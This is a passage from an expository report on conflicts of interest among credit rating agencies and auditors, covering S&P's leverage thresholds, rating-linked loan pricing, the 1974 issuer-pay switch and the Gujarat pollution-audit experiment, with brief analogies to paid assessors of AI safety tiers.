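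It is harder to say whether S&P was too lenient in the 68 percent of breaches where it did nothing. The typical breach did not continue into the following year, and an agency that rates through the cycle is supposed to ignore temporary problems. S&P was also 9.1 percentage points more likely to take negative action for each of the next three years in which the company was in breach, which suggests that its analysts could partly tell lasting trouble from a bad year. But a breach can also end because S&P has loosened the limit.

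S&P loosened a limit for Oracle, a software company that has borrowed heavily to build data centres. In 2025 Oracle was rated BBB, with a debt limit of 3.5 times earnings. That autumn S&P raised the limit to 4 and kept the rating, reasoning that Oracle had to spend before it could earn, according to an Investing.com news page headed *Pilgrim Global buys Sable Offshore (SOC) shares worth $14.7m*. In July 2026 S&P cut Oracle to BBB-minus, the lowest investment grade. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports that S&P expected the ratio of debt to earnings to reach the mid-4s in the coming financial year.

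An analysis on the website of the stock exchange Euronext gives S&P's estimate of the ratio in May 2026 as 3.6. S&P therefore cut the rating after Oracle had crossed the old limit but before it crossed the new one. The next downgrade threshold is 4.5, and S&P's analyst expects the ratio to peak at 4.4.

A looser limit is normal after a downgrade, so the move from 4 to 4.5 isn't suspicious in itself. The earlier move from 3.5 to 4 is harder to explain, because the grade stayed the same. Koharki (2026), in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, accepts that agencies may give a company time to prove its business model but thinks Oracle's figures are too weak for investment grade. Bond investors were also doubtful. Oracle's ten-year bonds yielded about 6.5 percent, well above the average for BBB borrowers, according to The Next Web's *Oracle is one notch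 above junk after S&P downgrade* (2026).

Huang and colleagues count only downgrades and lowered outlooks as negative actions, so their figures don't show how often S&P changed the threshold instead of the rating.

### Which companies get more room

A company's grade and industry together explain about two-thirds of the differences in thresholds. The rest depends on the company, and S&P's commercial interests seem to matter. Thresholds were looser for companies that accounted for more of the new bonds S&P rated in their industry that year. They were also looser in industries where Fitch rated a larger share of the bonds, so S&P's clients could more easily switch to another agency.

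Both results hold after allowing for the company's size, profits, debts and later borrowing, but they are still correlations. A company that issues many bonds may deserve looser thresholds for reasons its accounts don't show. Large companies otherwise got tighter thresholds, which Huang and colleagues attribute to S&P's fear of a conspicuous mistake. The commercial effect is therefore only one of several influences, and riskier companies still got tighter thresholds on average.

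### Why companies end up just inside the limit

Noticeably more companies finished the year slightly inside their threshold than slightly past it. The numbers would be about equal if companies ignored the thresholds. This jump at the threshold is clear for FFO-to-debt, but for debt-to-EBITDA it is significant only at the 10 percent level. Neither ratio showed a significant jump when Huang and colleagues replaced each company's threshold with the average for its grade and industry. Companies therefore seem to respond to the thresholds published for them individually.

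Their finances also improved after S&P set a tight threshold. When the threshold was tighter by one typical swing in the company's ratio, debt-to-EBITDA fell by an extra 0.19 over the next year, or 0.25 for speculative-grade companies. These companies borrowed less, and their sales and earnings grew faster. Investment-grade companies also kept more cash by cutting dividends and share buybacks.

Some of that improvement would have happened anyway. A company with an unusually high debt ratio this year will be close to its limit, and such a ratio tends to fall on its own. Huang and colleagues checked for this by repeating the test with the average thresholds, and still found an improvement, but a much smaller one. The effort was also often not enough, because companies with tight thresholds remained more likely than others to breach them.

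Borrowing less makes a company safer, so part of the response was a real improvement. But a company can also improve a ratio without becoming safer. Research spending counts as a cost, so cutting it raises this year's earnings. Suppose a company owes $610 million, earns $200 million and spends $100 million on research. Its debt is 3.05 times its earnings. If it cuts research by a tenth, its earnings rise to $210 million and the ratio falls to 2.9. The company still owes as much as before, and it may have fewer products to sell in five years.

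Begley (2015), in *Real costs of corporate credit ratings*, found companies doing this. He studied companies about to issue bonds, when a rating matters most, and the general cut-offs in the agencies' criteria, which are often round numbers such as 2.0 and 3.0. CPA Practice Advisor's *How Trying to Improve a Business' Credit Rating Can Hurt Profits* (2014) gives figures from an earlier version of the work. Companies near a cut-off were 40 percent more likely than similar companies to reduce research spending, and they cut it by about 10 percent relative to those companies. In the years after the bond issue, they were about 25 percent more likely to have a drop in citations of their patents by other inventors, and 12 percent more likely to have a drop in return on operating assets.

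Begley describes this as a drawback of publishing rating criteria. The companies he studied were reacting to general cut-offs, so we can't tell from his results how many companies just inside S&P's individual thresholds got there by cutting research. S&P has advised companies not to run their business with a particular rating in mind.

Companies also respond when only the measurement changes. In 2006 Moody's changed several of its adjustments to companies' reported debt, and Kisgen (2012) found that the companies most affected changed their borrowing and investment in 2007. Moody's changes mattered most to companies near the edge of investment grade and to those with rating triggers in their bonds. Their businesses were no riskier than before, so they were probably managing Moody's measure of their debt. If the new adjustments measured debt better, though, this may also have made them safer.

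The clustering could also arise without any action by companies. S&P already has its own forecast when it sets each limit, as when it gave Oracle a limit of 4.5 and forecast a peak of 4.4. If it often sets the limit slightly beyond where it expects the company to be, many companies will finish just inside it. The test with average thresholds can't rule this out, because those averages don't depend on the forecast for any one company.

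### When a downgrade costs the client money

Huang and colleagues found S&P slow to act on its own warning signs but could not show that money was the reason. A better test would compare downgrades that cost the client a lot with downgrades that cost it little. Bank loans with pricing grids, which raise a borrower's interest rate as its rating falls, allow this comparison.

*Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) studied 1,988 such loans to 510 companies between 2000 and 2016. One was a $2.25 billion credit line that Disney arranged in 2005. Its grid included these steps, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) above a standard market rate.

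| Disney's rating | Interest above the market rate |
| --- | --- |
| AA-minus or better | 11.5 |
| A-plus or A | 13 |
| A-minus | 14 |
| BBB-minus or worse | 30 |

A downgrade from A-plus to A would have cost Disney nothing, but a further downgrade to A-minus would have cost it up to $225,000 a year. Herpfer and Maturana use uneven steps like these to compare the same company at times when a downgrade would be expensive and times when it would be cheap. They also control for the company's current rating, its finances, the terms of the loan and the state of the economy in each quarter.

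On average, a one-notch downgrade would have raised a loan's interest by 13.7 basis points. When this extra interest was one standard deviation (about 12 basis points) higher, the chance of a downgrade in a given quarter was 0.67 percentage points lower, a 26 percent fall from the average of 2.57 percent. Over a full year, the chance would drop from about 9.9 to 7.4 percent. Among companies that the agencies eventually downgraded, the same difference in interest was associated with a delay of about 155 days.

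Three further results suggest that the agencies were responding to their clients' costs:

- The effect was stronger when the agency's own rating set the interest rate, either because it was the only rating or because it was the better of two.
- The effect was stronger for clients likely to bring the agency more business, though one of the two measures of this lost its significance in the strictest version of the test.
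- The effect was absent for loans whose interest depended on accounting ratios, where a downgrade would not change the rate.

Kraft (2015), in *Do rating agencies cater?*, similarly found that Moody's adjusted companies' accounts more favourably when they had rating-linked loans. This effect was smaller when Fitch also rated the company, whereas S&P set looser thresholds where Fitch was strong. These findings could both hold, because a rival can push an agency to be more lenient by competing for its clients, or stricter by publishing lower ratings that make the agency look careless.

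### Other explanations for the missing downgrades

Companies might accept a steep rating-linked grid because they privately expect to do well. They would then have fewer downgrades because they deserved fewer. In support of this view, Bannier and Wiemann (2014) found that borrowers with steeper grids paid less interest at first and performed better later.

When Herpfer and Maturana compared different loans to the same company, steeper grids came with higher initial interest, and borrowers facing costly downgrades did not later do better than the others. Leaving out the first two years of each loan, when managers' private information would be most useful, barely changed the main result. When they looked only at changes in cost within a single loan after the company had signed the contract, the effect was about twice as large.

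Borrowers might instead be hiding bad news. A study by Xia Zhang, described in the American Accounting Association's *Role of credit agencies in determining firms' interest costs on bank loans* (2018), found that companies with rating-linked loans were more likely to get better ratings by making their accounts look healthier. For example, they might collect bills early or pay suppliers late. The rating agencies only partly saw through this.

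Herpfer and Maturana tested this explanation using the fall in commodity prices, which halved between mid-2014 and the end of 2015. Everyone knew that oil and mining companies were in trouble, so if hidden information explained the missing downgrades, the cost of a downgrade should have mattered less for these companies. Instead, it mattered much more, and the downgrades fell mainly on borrowers for whom a downgrade cost little. However, there were only 16 downgrades in these industries during the shock, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

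Zhang found that making a company's accounts look better worked less well when a better rating would save the company a lot, apparently because the agencies looked harder. But Herpfer and Maturana found that the agencies were most lenient when the stakes were high. Both could be true if agencies examine such clients closely and still hesitate to downgrade them.

Two findings count against the most charitable explanation, which is that agencies want to avoid doing harm because a downgrade can itself make default more likely, as in Manso's model. First, the effect was no stronger for companies one notch above speculative grade, where a downgrade does the most damage. Second, agencies seemed readier to upgrade a company when this would save it more interest, and a wish to avoid harm would not explain this, since an upgrade does the company no harm. The evidence for the second finding is weaker,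 and is significant at the usual level only in some versions of the test.

The median downgrade would have cost the borrower only about $520,000 a year, on loans that averaged $914 million. That is unlikely to push a company that borrows on that scale towards default, so fear of doing harm is not a very convincing motive. But saving a client that amount also seems a small favour for an agency to risk its reputation over. Perhaps the analysts were responding more to a client's complaints than to the sum involved.

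The study also gives stronger evidence that agencies hesitated than that the resulting ratings were wrong. If agencies had spared risky clients a downgrade, companies facing costly downgrades should have been closer to default than others with the same rating. Herpfer and Maturana found a significant difference only when they compared companies in the same industry and year.

### The settlements

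In February 2015 S&P paid $1.375 billion to settle government claims over its ratings of mortgage securities and CDOs, and Moody's paid $864 million in January 2017. Both agencies renewed their commitment to the quality of their ratings. Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the link between the cost of a downgrade and its likelihood weakened after S&P's settlement, and no change in the link after the 2008 crisis.

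The data end in December 2016, so they cover only seven quarters after S&P's settlement and none after Moody's. Downgrades are rare, so a modest improvement could easily have gone unnoticed. The settlements also concerned a different product. Still, the agencies had faced public criticism for several years before 2015 and could have changed how they treated corporate clients in that time, but the figures show no improvement in those years.

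### Heavier penalties and reluctant assessors

A pricing grid protects lenders less if a bigger penalty makes the agency less willing to downgrade. Suppose a lender raises the extra interest due after a downgrade from the average of 13.7 basis points to 25.8, an increase of one standard deviation. The penalty is 88 percent larger, but the chance of a downgrade falls by 26 percent, so expected extra interest rises by only 39 percent. The lender still gains on average, but the rating becomes less reliable for everyone else who uses it.

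The banks that made the loans seem to have known this, since they charged more at the start when the grid was steeper. Investors who later bought the loans apparently allowed for it less fully, although that finding is based on only 75 loans. The banks also sold the loans with steeper grids sooner, so they had less reason to complain about a late downgrade.

A paid assessor of AI systems would face the same conflict if developers lost sales or permissions when their tier was lowered and the assessor depended on those developers for future work. It would then be most reluctant to lower a tier when the downgrade would have the largest consequences. If test results had published limits, developers would game them in the same way if improving a score were easier than making the system safer. The assessor could also avoid a downgrade by moving the limit.

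## S and P's switch to issuer payment in 1974: does the payer change the rating?

Until July 1974, S&P sold its bond ratings to investors. It then began charging the companies whose bonds it rated, as Moody's had done since 1970. Both agencies rated many of the same bonds before and after the switch, so economists can compare their grades. After the switch, S&P's grades rose relative to Moody's by about a fifth of a rating category, until the two agencies' grades no longer differed. So the payer seems to affect the rating, but the evidence is divided on whether the higher grades were less accurate.

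### Why agencies stopped selling ratings to investors

Agencies had mainly sold their ratings to investors since 1909. But a rating is only a few letters long, so a subscriber can easily pass it on to people who haven't paid. The economist Lawrence White observed that the switch to issuer payment coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying (cited in Becker and Milbourn, 2011, *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*).

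That timing doesn't prove that copying caused the change, and agencies had other reasons to want it. Bush writes in *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies* that subscriptions no longer covered the cost of analysing larger and more complicated markets. Agencies that worked for investors also relied on the same public information as everyone else, and before 1970 their ratings did no better than other measures of credit risk. A company that pays for a rating has a reason to show the agency its private figures.

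Companies were willing to pay because a trusted rating makes borrowing cheaper. In 2008 S&P charged most corporate borrowers up to 4.25 basis points of the amount they raised, with a minimum of $67,500. On a $500 million bond, that is at most $212,500. If the rating lowers the bond's yield by 10 basis points, the company saves $500,000 every year. Charging companies also let the agencies publish their ratings for everyone. By 2011, 99 percent of outstanding ratings from agencies registered with the SEC came from the issuer-pays model.

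### The same bonds under two payment systems

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) studied corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978, using Moody's rating of each bond as a benchmark for S&P's.

| Period | Who paid Moody's | Who paid S&P | S&P's grades compared with Moody's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1971 to mid-1974 | Issuers | Investors | Lower |
| Mid-1974 to 1978 | Issuers | Issuers | No different |

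If S&P's grades had risen because companies became safer, Moody's grades should have risen too, and the gap between the agencies would have remained. The gap closed, which suggests that something changed at S&P.

The average increase was about 20 percent of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. Jiang and his co-authors estimate that the increase lowered a bond's yield by roughly 10 basis points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974, or over $222,000 in 2010 dollars.

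S&P might have changed something else in mid-1974, such as its staff or methods, and comparing two agencies can't rule this out. But Jiang and colleagues also found that S&P raised its grades only for bonds likely to bring it higher fees and for bonds of lower credit quality, whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. A general change of method would probably have affected other bonds too.

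### Whether the higher ratings were also better

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) covers the same period, including Moody's earlier switch, and is more favourable to issuer payment. Bonsall found that issuer-paid agencies became more accurate and timely at predicting default relative to investor-paid ones. When the issuer-paid agency gave the higher rating, the company tended to be more profitable later. Differences between the two agencies' ratings were also associated with narrower gaps between bonds' buying and selling prices, a sign that traders were less worried that others knew more than they did. Bonsall argues that the higher grades Jiang and his co-authors found were better informed, because companies that pay an agency tell it more.

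Both findings can be right. Suppose an agency paid by investors gives 100 companies the same grade because it estimates from public information that each has a 1 percent chance of defaulting within a year. When the companies start paying, they show the agency private figures, and it learns from them that the chance is 0.5 percent for 50 of the companies and 1.5 percent for the other 50. An impartial agency would raise the safer companies' grades by one step and lower the others by one step. An agency worried about losing clients might raise the safer companies' grades and leave the others unchanged.

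The second agency's grades would be half a step higher on average, and they would still rank the companies better than before. But the same grade would mean a 1.5 percent chance of default instead of 1 percent. A lender who uses ratings to compare borrowers would be better off, while a fund that can buy anything above a fixed grade would be taking more risk than its rules were meant to allow.

All of Bonsall's results could occur in this example. They are good evidence that issuer payment brought better information, but they don't show that the whole increase in S&P's grades was deserved. It might have been, if S&P had previously given companies lower grades because it knew too little about them. A more direct test would compare how often bonds with the same S&P grade defaulted before and after the switch.

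### How a third large agency affected the other two

If paying for ratings lets companies push them up, companies should have more influence when they can switch to another agency. Becker and Milbourn tested this using the growth of Fitch, which merged with a European agency, IBCA, in 1997 and bought two more agencies in 2000. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007.

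Fitch grew much faster in some industries than in others. Its average share of ratings in real estate rose from 17 percent in 1995–2000 to 42 percent in 2001–2006. Among airlines, shipping, trucking and pipeline companies, it rose only from 12 to 15 percent. Becker and Milbourn could therefore compare how S&P's and Moody's ratings changed in industries where Fitch became a serious rival and in industries where it did not.

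The older agencies' ratings rose more where Fitch grew more. When Fitch's market share was one standard deviation (14.2 percentage points) higher, company ratings averaged 0.19 notches higher, as if one company in five had moved up a notch. When Becker and Milbourn followed the same companies over time and allowed for changes in their finances, the effect fell to about one company in nine and was significant only at the 10 percent level. For individual bonds, the effect was about one in 17.

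The ratings also explained less of the difference between bonds' yields and became worse at predicting default. S&P's speculative-grade companies were 7.7 times as likely as its investment-grade companies to default within three years in industries and years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high. Both ratios come from one version of the test and are less certain than they look, because only about 1 percent of companies in the data defaulted within three years.

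Ordinary rating shopping can't explain the results. S&P and Moody's rate almost every public corporate bond in the US whether or not the company pays, so a company can't suppress a low grade by refusing to buy it. Bonds that Fitch rated tended to have slightly lower grades from S&P and Moody's, probably because companies went to Fitch when they were unhappy with those grades.

But Fitch's growth was not random, so something that made an industry attractive to Fitch might also have affected S&P's grades. Becker and Milbourn found no link between Fitch's growth and an industry's profits or borrowing. Accounting figures also predicted default just as well where Fitch was strong, which suggests those industries were not harder to assess. They also repeated the test using only the growth predicted from Fitch's share in 1995. These checks make the result more convincing, but a comparison across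 industries can't rule out every other cause.

More competition can sometimes improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn cite Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, who found that ratings of insurers became more informative after S&P entered a market that one agency, A.M. Best, had dominated. Adding a second agency may help in a way that adding a third does not.

### Agencies that investors pay

A few smaller agencies still charge investors. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compares Moody's with one of them, Rapid Ratings. Moody's ratings were steadier but slower to show that a company was in danger of default. Moody's deliberately avoids frequent changes, which would explain part of the delay, but its ratings still lagged after Cornaggia and Cornaggia adjusted for this. Rapid Ratings was also better at ranking companies by risk.

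Kashyap and Kovrijnykh (2013) report in *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?* that the same research also found that Moody's generous ratings were concentrated among bonds on the edge of investment grade. Regulated investors could not have bought these bonds if they had been rated lower, so some of the inflation may have suited the buyers as well as the issuers.

A comparison of two agencies can't show whether their ratings differ because of who pays them or because of how they work. Results for another investor-paid agency, Egan-Jones, suggest that the agency may matter more than the payment model. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, found that S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, whereas Fitch was less strict than Egan-Jones and no more accurate. If payment by investors made ratings better, Egan-Jones's ratings should have been better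 than those of both S&P and Fitch.

Qin and Zhou found that Egan-Jones, which investors pay, consistently updated its ratings more often than the three large issuer-paid agencies and made fewer downgrades of several notches at once, but also reversed itself more often. The three issuer-paid agencies behaved much like one another. This is the trade-off in Löffler's model, in which an agency that wants to avoid reversals has to wait longer before changing a grade. Investor payment may make an agency more willing to accept reversals, because its subscribers are paying for early news.

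An investor-paid agency can also improve its rivals' ratings. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality...*, compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began covering it. S&P's ratings became more responsive to changes in credit risk, and its rating changes carried more information for the market, probably because a second rating from an agency the company doesn't pay makes a lenient one easier to spot.

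Companies may have caused some of the improvement. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* reports that managers voluntarily disclosed more bad news after Egan-Jones began covering their company, especially where issuer-paid agencies tended to inflate ratings. S&P would then have had more information, even if it felt no extra pressure to be strict. Egan-Jones also chose which companies to cover, and may have chosen those whose credit risk was about to attract attention anyway.

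Fitch and Egan-Jones thus seem to have had opposite effects on S&P, though both were competitors. Fitch competed with S&P for the same clients, and a company could reward it for a favourable rating. Egan-Jones earned nothing from the companies it rated, so S&P could not take business from Egan-Jones by giving them more generous ratings.

Investor-paid agencies' advantage in timeliness may have shrunk over time. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness...* (2019) found that their rating changes led those of issuer-paid agencies by less after US reforms that began in 2002. From then on, each group's rating changes helped to predict the other's.

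Investors who pay for ratings also have a stake in them. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports that on at least three occasions Sean Egan, the founder and main analyst of the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones, learned whether a client stood to gain from a rise or a fall in the price of its investment. In *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, Fazeli (2020) found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Such upgrades would benefit investors subject to capital rules, who could earn the high yield while setting aside less capital.

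*Credit Rating Agencies* (Mandel, 2020), a think-tank paper that defends issuer payment, adds that funds prefer slow downgrades of bonds they already own, because a downgrade makes their portfolio look worse to their customers. This fits what asset managers told Moody's after Enron. Making such funds pay for ratings would therefore not necessarily speed up downgrades.

### What S&P did after losing a market

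In 2011 S&P damaged its reputation in one small market. Baghai and Becker (2016), in *Reputation and Competition in the Credit Ratings Market*, studied how S&P tried to recover.

In December 2010 S&P changed how it rated "fusion" deals, which are securities backed by a mix of large and small mortgages on commercial property. Its new method of calculating whether a property's income would cover its loan payments tended to let issuers put less protection beneath the highly rated tranches, but S&P's reports to investors still showed figures from the old method. In July 2011, after investors asked questions, S&P announced a review. The next day it withdrew its preliminary ratings from a $1.5 billion Goldman Sachs deal that was about to close.

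The withdrawal held up the deal for weeks and angered the issuers and investors. S&P rated no fusion deals for more than a year. In September 2012 it published new criteria, which some people in the market called lenient, and JP Morgan hired it for a deal within weeks. JP Morgan also hired three other agencies, apparently to reassure investors worried about S&P's involvement.

Baghai and Becker compared S&P's grades with those that Moody's and Fitch gave the same tranches, using 153 fusion deals from 2008 to 2014. Before July 2011, S&P had not disagreed with the other two on any tranche. After its return, its grades averaged about a tenth of a notch higher than theirs. Senior tranches nearly always get AAA from every agency, so the agencies can rarely disagree on them. When Baghai and Becker left out tranches that every agency had rated AAA, S&P's grades were between a fifth and a quarter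 of a notch higher.

S&P was more generous only on larger deals and for issuers with a larger share of the market, which were the most valuable business to win back. Its ratings of other commercial mortgage deals, where it had never lost business, did not change relative to its rivals', so a general change in S&P's views is an unlikely explanation.

The earlier record of perfect agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because none of the three agencies rated a fusion deal between mid-2008 and mid-2010. The increase was also small, but it happened in a market where investors were already suspicious of S&P and could usually compare its grades with at least one other agency's. It might be larger for an agency under less scrutiny.

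S&P recovered part of its lost business. The gap between its market share and its rivals' was about 28 percentage points smaller after the shutout than during it. Baghai and Becker can't show that higher grades won the business back, since S&P might also have lowered its fees. The SEC later charged S&P with misconduct over both episodes and barred it from rating fusion deals for a year from January 2015. S&P paid about $58 million to settle these and related charges.

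S&P quickly lost the business because of a mistake, but the loss came after it had publicly withdrawn ratings it could no longer defend, and it then loosened its criteria. Another agency might conclude that S&P would have done better to keep quiet about those ratings.

### When reputation is not enough

The agencies' argument that reputation keeps them honest can be written as a condition. Let *G* be the extra profit an agency earns from inflating a rating, *q* the probability that its customers find out, and *R* the value of the future business it would then lose. Inflating the rating is unprofitable as long as

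*G* < *q* × *R*.

Economists have described several ways this can fail. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh summarise a model by Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro in which an agency learns how risky a security is and can lie about it, though investors find out afterwards. Some investors are naive and take the rating at face value. As in Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's model, ratings become less accurate in booms because the agency's reputation is at less risk (a lower *q* × *R*). In this model, booms also bring more naive investors to sell to (a higher *G*). Competition makes the problem worse because an issuer can choose among more agencies and show naive investors only its best rating. Herpfer and Maturana cite this model and one by Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet as showing that concern for reputation doesn't always stop agencies from favouring clients.

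For many bonds, an agency that gives an inaccurate rating is unlikely to be found out, even in normal times. Agencies first rate some corporate bonds ten or twenty years before they mature, and most bonds never default. Becker and Milbourn contrast this with stock analysts, whose short-term predictions investors can soon check. Research has found that competition improves analysts' work. But investors indirectly pay for that work, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference between analysts and rating agencies comes from faster feedback.

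Competition can raise or lower *R*. If rivals drive down future profits, an agency has less to lose from a bad reputation. Becker and Milbourn explain the effect of Fitch this way. But customers can't punish a bad agency by leaving if there is no other agency to use. Ratings could therefore be poor when there are too many agencies or too few.

Events after 2008 suggest that customers had too few alternatives to the three large agencies. DeHaan recounts that the heads of all three acknowledged to Congress that "incredible failures" had made their mortgage ratings hard to believe. Lenders then relied less on corporate ratings, but the same agencies still accounted for 95.1 percent of outstanding bond ratings worldwide in 2019, according to Bush.

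### Paying for accuracy

An agency might also do careless work without favouring anyone. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh model this problem by assuming that accurate ratings take effort that nobody else can observe. To get that effort in their model, the agency's fee must depend on whether its rating turns out to be right. They compare what happens when the company orders the rating with what happens when investors do.

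A rating agency works harder and makes fewer mistakes when investors order the rating. But investors also order ratings that cost more than they are worth to society, so which system is better overall depends on what people already believe about the project. Competition between agencies lowers their fees, so they work less, which matches what happened when Fitch grew.

In their model, downgrades can also come late for a reason unrelated to pleasing clients. Suppose a project needs money twice, and the agency rates it both times. Customers can make the agency as careful as possible the first time by paying it only if both ratings agree and the project performs as rated. But if the agency then discovers a mistake, it will earn nothing whatever it does, so it has no reason to work on the second rating. The best available contract pays it something for correcting a mistake, but less than would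 be ideal at that point, because a generous payment would make the first mistake less costly. As a result, the agency is slow to admit that it was wrong.

### Why companies still pay

Issuer payment has survived decades of criticism, partly because the problem of copying has never gone away. Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings*, suggest another reason, which is that ratings bought by companies may make them behave better. In their basic model, a company's value is

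*X* = *A* + θ,

where *A* is the effort of the insider who controls it and θ is everything else that affects its value, such as its technology or market. The agency has some information about each and combines them into one rating, with a weight *k* on effort.

Investors who trade on ratings want information about θ, the company's prospects. They can already work out how hard a sensible insider will try, so they gain nothing from a rating that measures effort, and an agency selling to them sets *k*, the weight on effort, to zero. An insider who may have to sell shares early wants the price to reflect effort, so an agency selling to the company makes *k* positive. That agency must still include θ, because the market would ignore a rating without it.

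In the version for credit ratings, the company has to refinance its debt before anyone knows whether it will default. If the rating doesn't reflect the insider's effort, working harder doesn't lower the company's interest rate, so the insider makes no effort, and lenders, expecting this, offer worse terms. With an issuer-paid rating, effort lowers the company's borrowing costs. If the company's credit quality is uncertain enough, the insider works as hard as if he or she could have made a binding promise about effort.

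This has some support, since companies borrowed less after S&P published tight thresholds for them. But some companies also respond to rating criteria by cutting research, so a rating can encourage the wrong kind of effort. The benefit is probably also smaller than in the model, because owners have reasons to avoid default even if no agency notices their efforts.

Chaigneau and Sahuguet show a possible benefit of issuer payment but don't measure whether it outweighs the harm from inflated grades. A publicly funded agency could provide the same benefit if its mandate required it, as with Manso's small fee.

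If developers paid for AI safety tiers, the tiers would be inflated in the same way if developers could choose among assessors and a generous tier could go undiscovered for years. Customers could pay instead only if assessors could keep non-payers from using the tiers, which would be difficult if laws or contracts required the tiers to be public. An assessor paid by customers might also be slow to lower a tier if those customers had built their business on the system. However, if independent assessors could see enough of a system to publish a second opinion, they might discipline the paid assessor as Egan-Jones seems to have disciplined S&P.

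## The Gujarat audit experiment: changing who chooses and pays the assessor

Research on credit ratings can't fully separate the effect of who pays from other differences between agencies, because nobody has randomly assigned bonds to agencies paid by different parties. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on pollution auditors in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They took away plants' power to choose and pay their auditors, and had other inspectors recheck some of the auditors' work. False reports that a plant was within the pollution limits fell by about 80 percent, and the plants polluted less.

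### How plants bought their audits

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat sued the state for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). The state's High Court responded by requiring heavily polluting plants to get an outside audit every year. An auditor visits the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Before the experiment, every plant chose and paid its own auditor.

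The scheme had safeguards. Auditors had to requalify every two years, a team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could also ban auditors who filed false reports.

These safeguards achieved little. Auditing a typical textile plant properly cost about 40,000 rupees ($800), but plants reported paying an average of 24,000, and auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors could not have taken all the measurements they reported. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review.

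### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered all 473 plants that needed an audit from a private firm in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned 233 of them to new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones.

| | Usual system | New rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
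| Who paid | The plant | A central pool of money raised for the study |
| Fee for an audit | Whatever the two agreed, on average 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
| Repeat measurements | None | A random 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |

Staff from engineering colleges took the repeat measurements. Their colleges audited a different class of plant, so they were not competing with the auditors for business. The staff arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.

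In the second year the auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the repeat ones. For each pollutant, Duflo and colleagues calculated

Δ = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) / *s*,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the repeat readings. They averaged Δ over six measures of water pollution and over three of air pollution, and then took the average of the two results. A score of zero meant that the auditor's readings matched the repeat ones on average. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

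A single mismatch is weak evidence of dishonesty, because a plant's emissions can change in ten days. But chance should raise readings about as often as it lowers them, so an auditor whose readings are consistently too low is probably not measuring honestly.

The new rules changed what an auditor could gain from a false report, the chance of discovery and the business the auditor could lose. Auditors could no longer win or keep clients by being lenient, so all they could gain was whatever bribe a plant might offer. Discovery also became likely. If each set of readings independently had a 20 percent chance of a repeat visit, an auditor who invented ten sets would have had an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of at least one recheck. Auditors also had better-paid work to lose, although in the first year nobody had told them what would happen if they did badly.

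### What happened to the audits

Near the end of the second year, Duflo and colleagues also sent inspectors to plants still audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that only 7 percent of these plants were over the limit for particulates (soot and dust) and that 73 percent were just inside it, at 75 to 100 percent of the limit. The inspectors found 59 percent over the limit and 19 percent just inside it. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, apparently because making up a reading just inside the limit was cheaper than measuring.

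It is hard to tell why companies cluster just inside S&P's published debt limits. In Gujarat, repeat measurements found no such cluster, which showed that the auditors had made up the one in their reports.

Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limits under the old rules and about 5 percent under the new ones. Some misreporting remained. Auditors still reported 39 percent of particulate readings as just inside the limit, while inspectors reported only 14 percent in that range.

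The improvement doesn't seem to have come from better auditors volunteering for the new scheme. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new rules. A stricter comparison, which also subtracts the repeat readings, gives a result in the same direction, but it is not statistically significant.

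Plants' advance notice of audits would not explain why so many readings landed just below the limit, and plants under the new rules had the same notice. It could have led even an honest auditor to find less pollution than an inspector who turned up unannounced, because plants could have run their filters harder on the day of the audit.

The new rules did not solve the problem of missing audits. About three in ten plants filed no report in a given year, even though the regulator could close a plant for not filing, and the share did not differ significantly between plants under the new rules and plants under the old ones. The dirtiest plants had the most to gain from not filing. The main results on false reports were almost unchanged after correcting for known differences between plants that filed and plants that didn't.

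### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, surveyors measured emissions at both groups of plants. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants audited under the new rules, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28 percent reduction. Nearly all of the drop was in water pollution.

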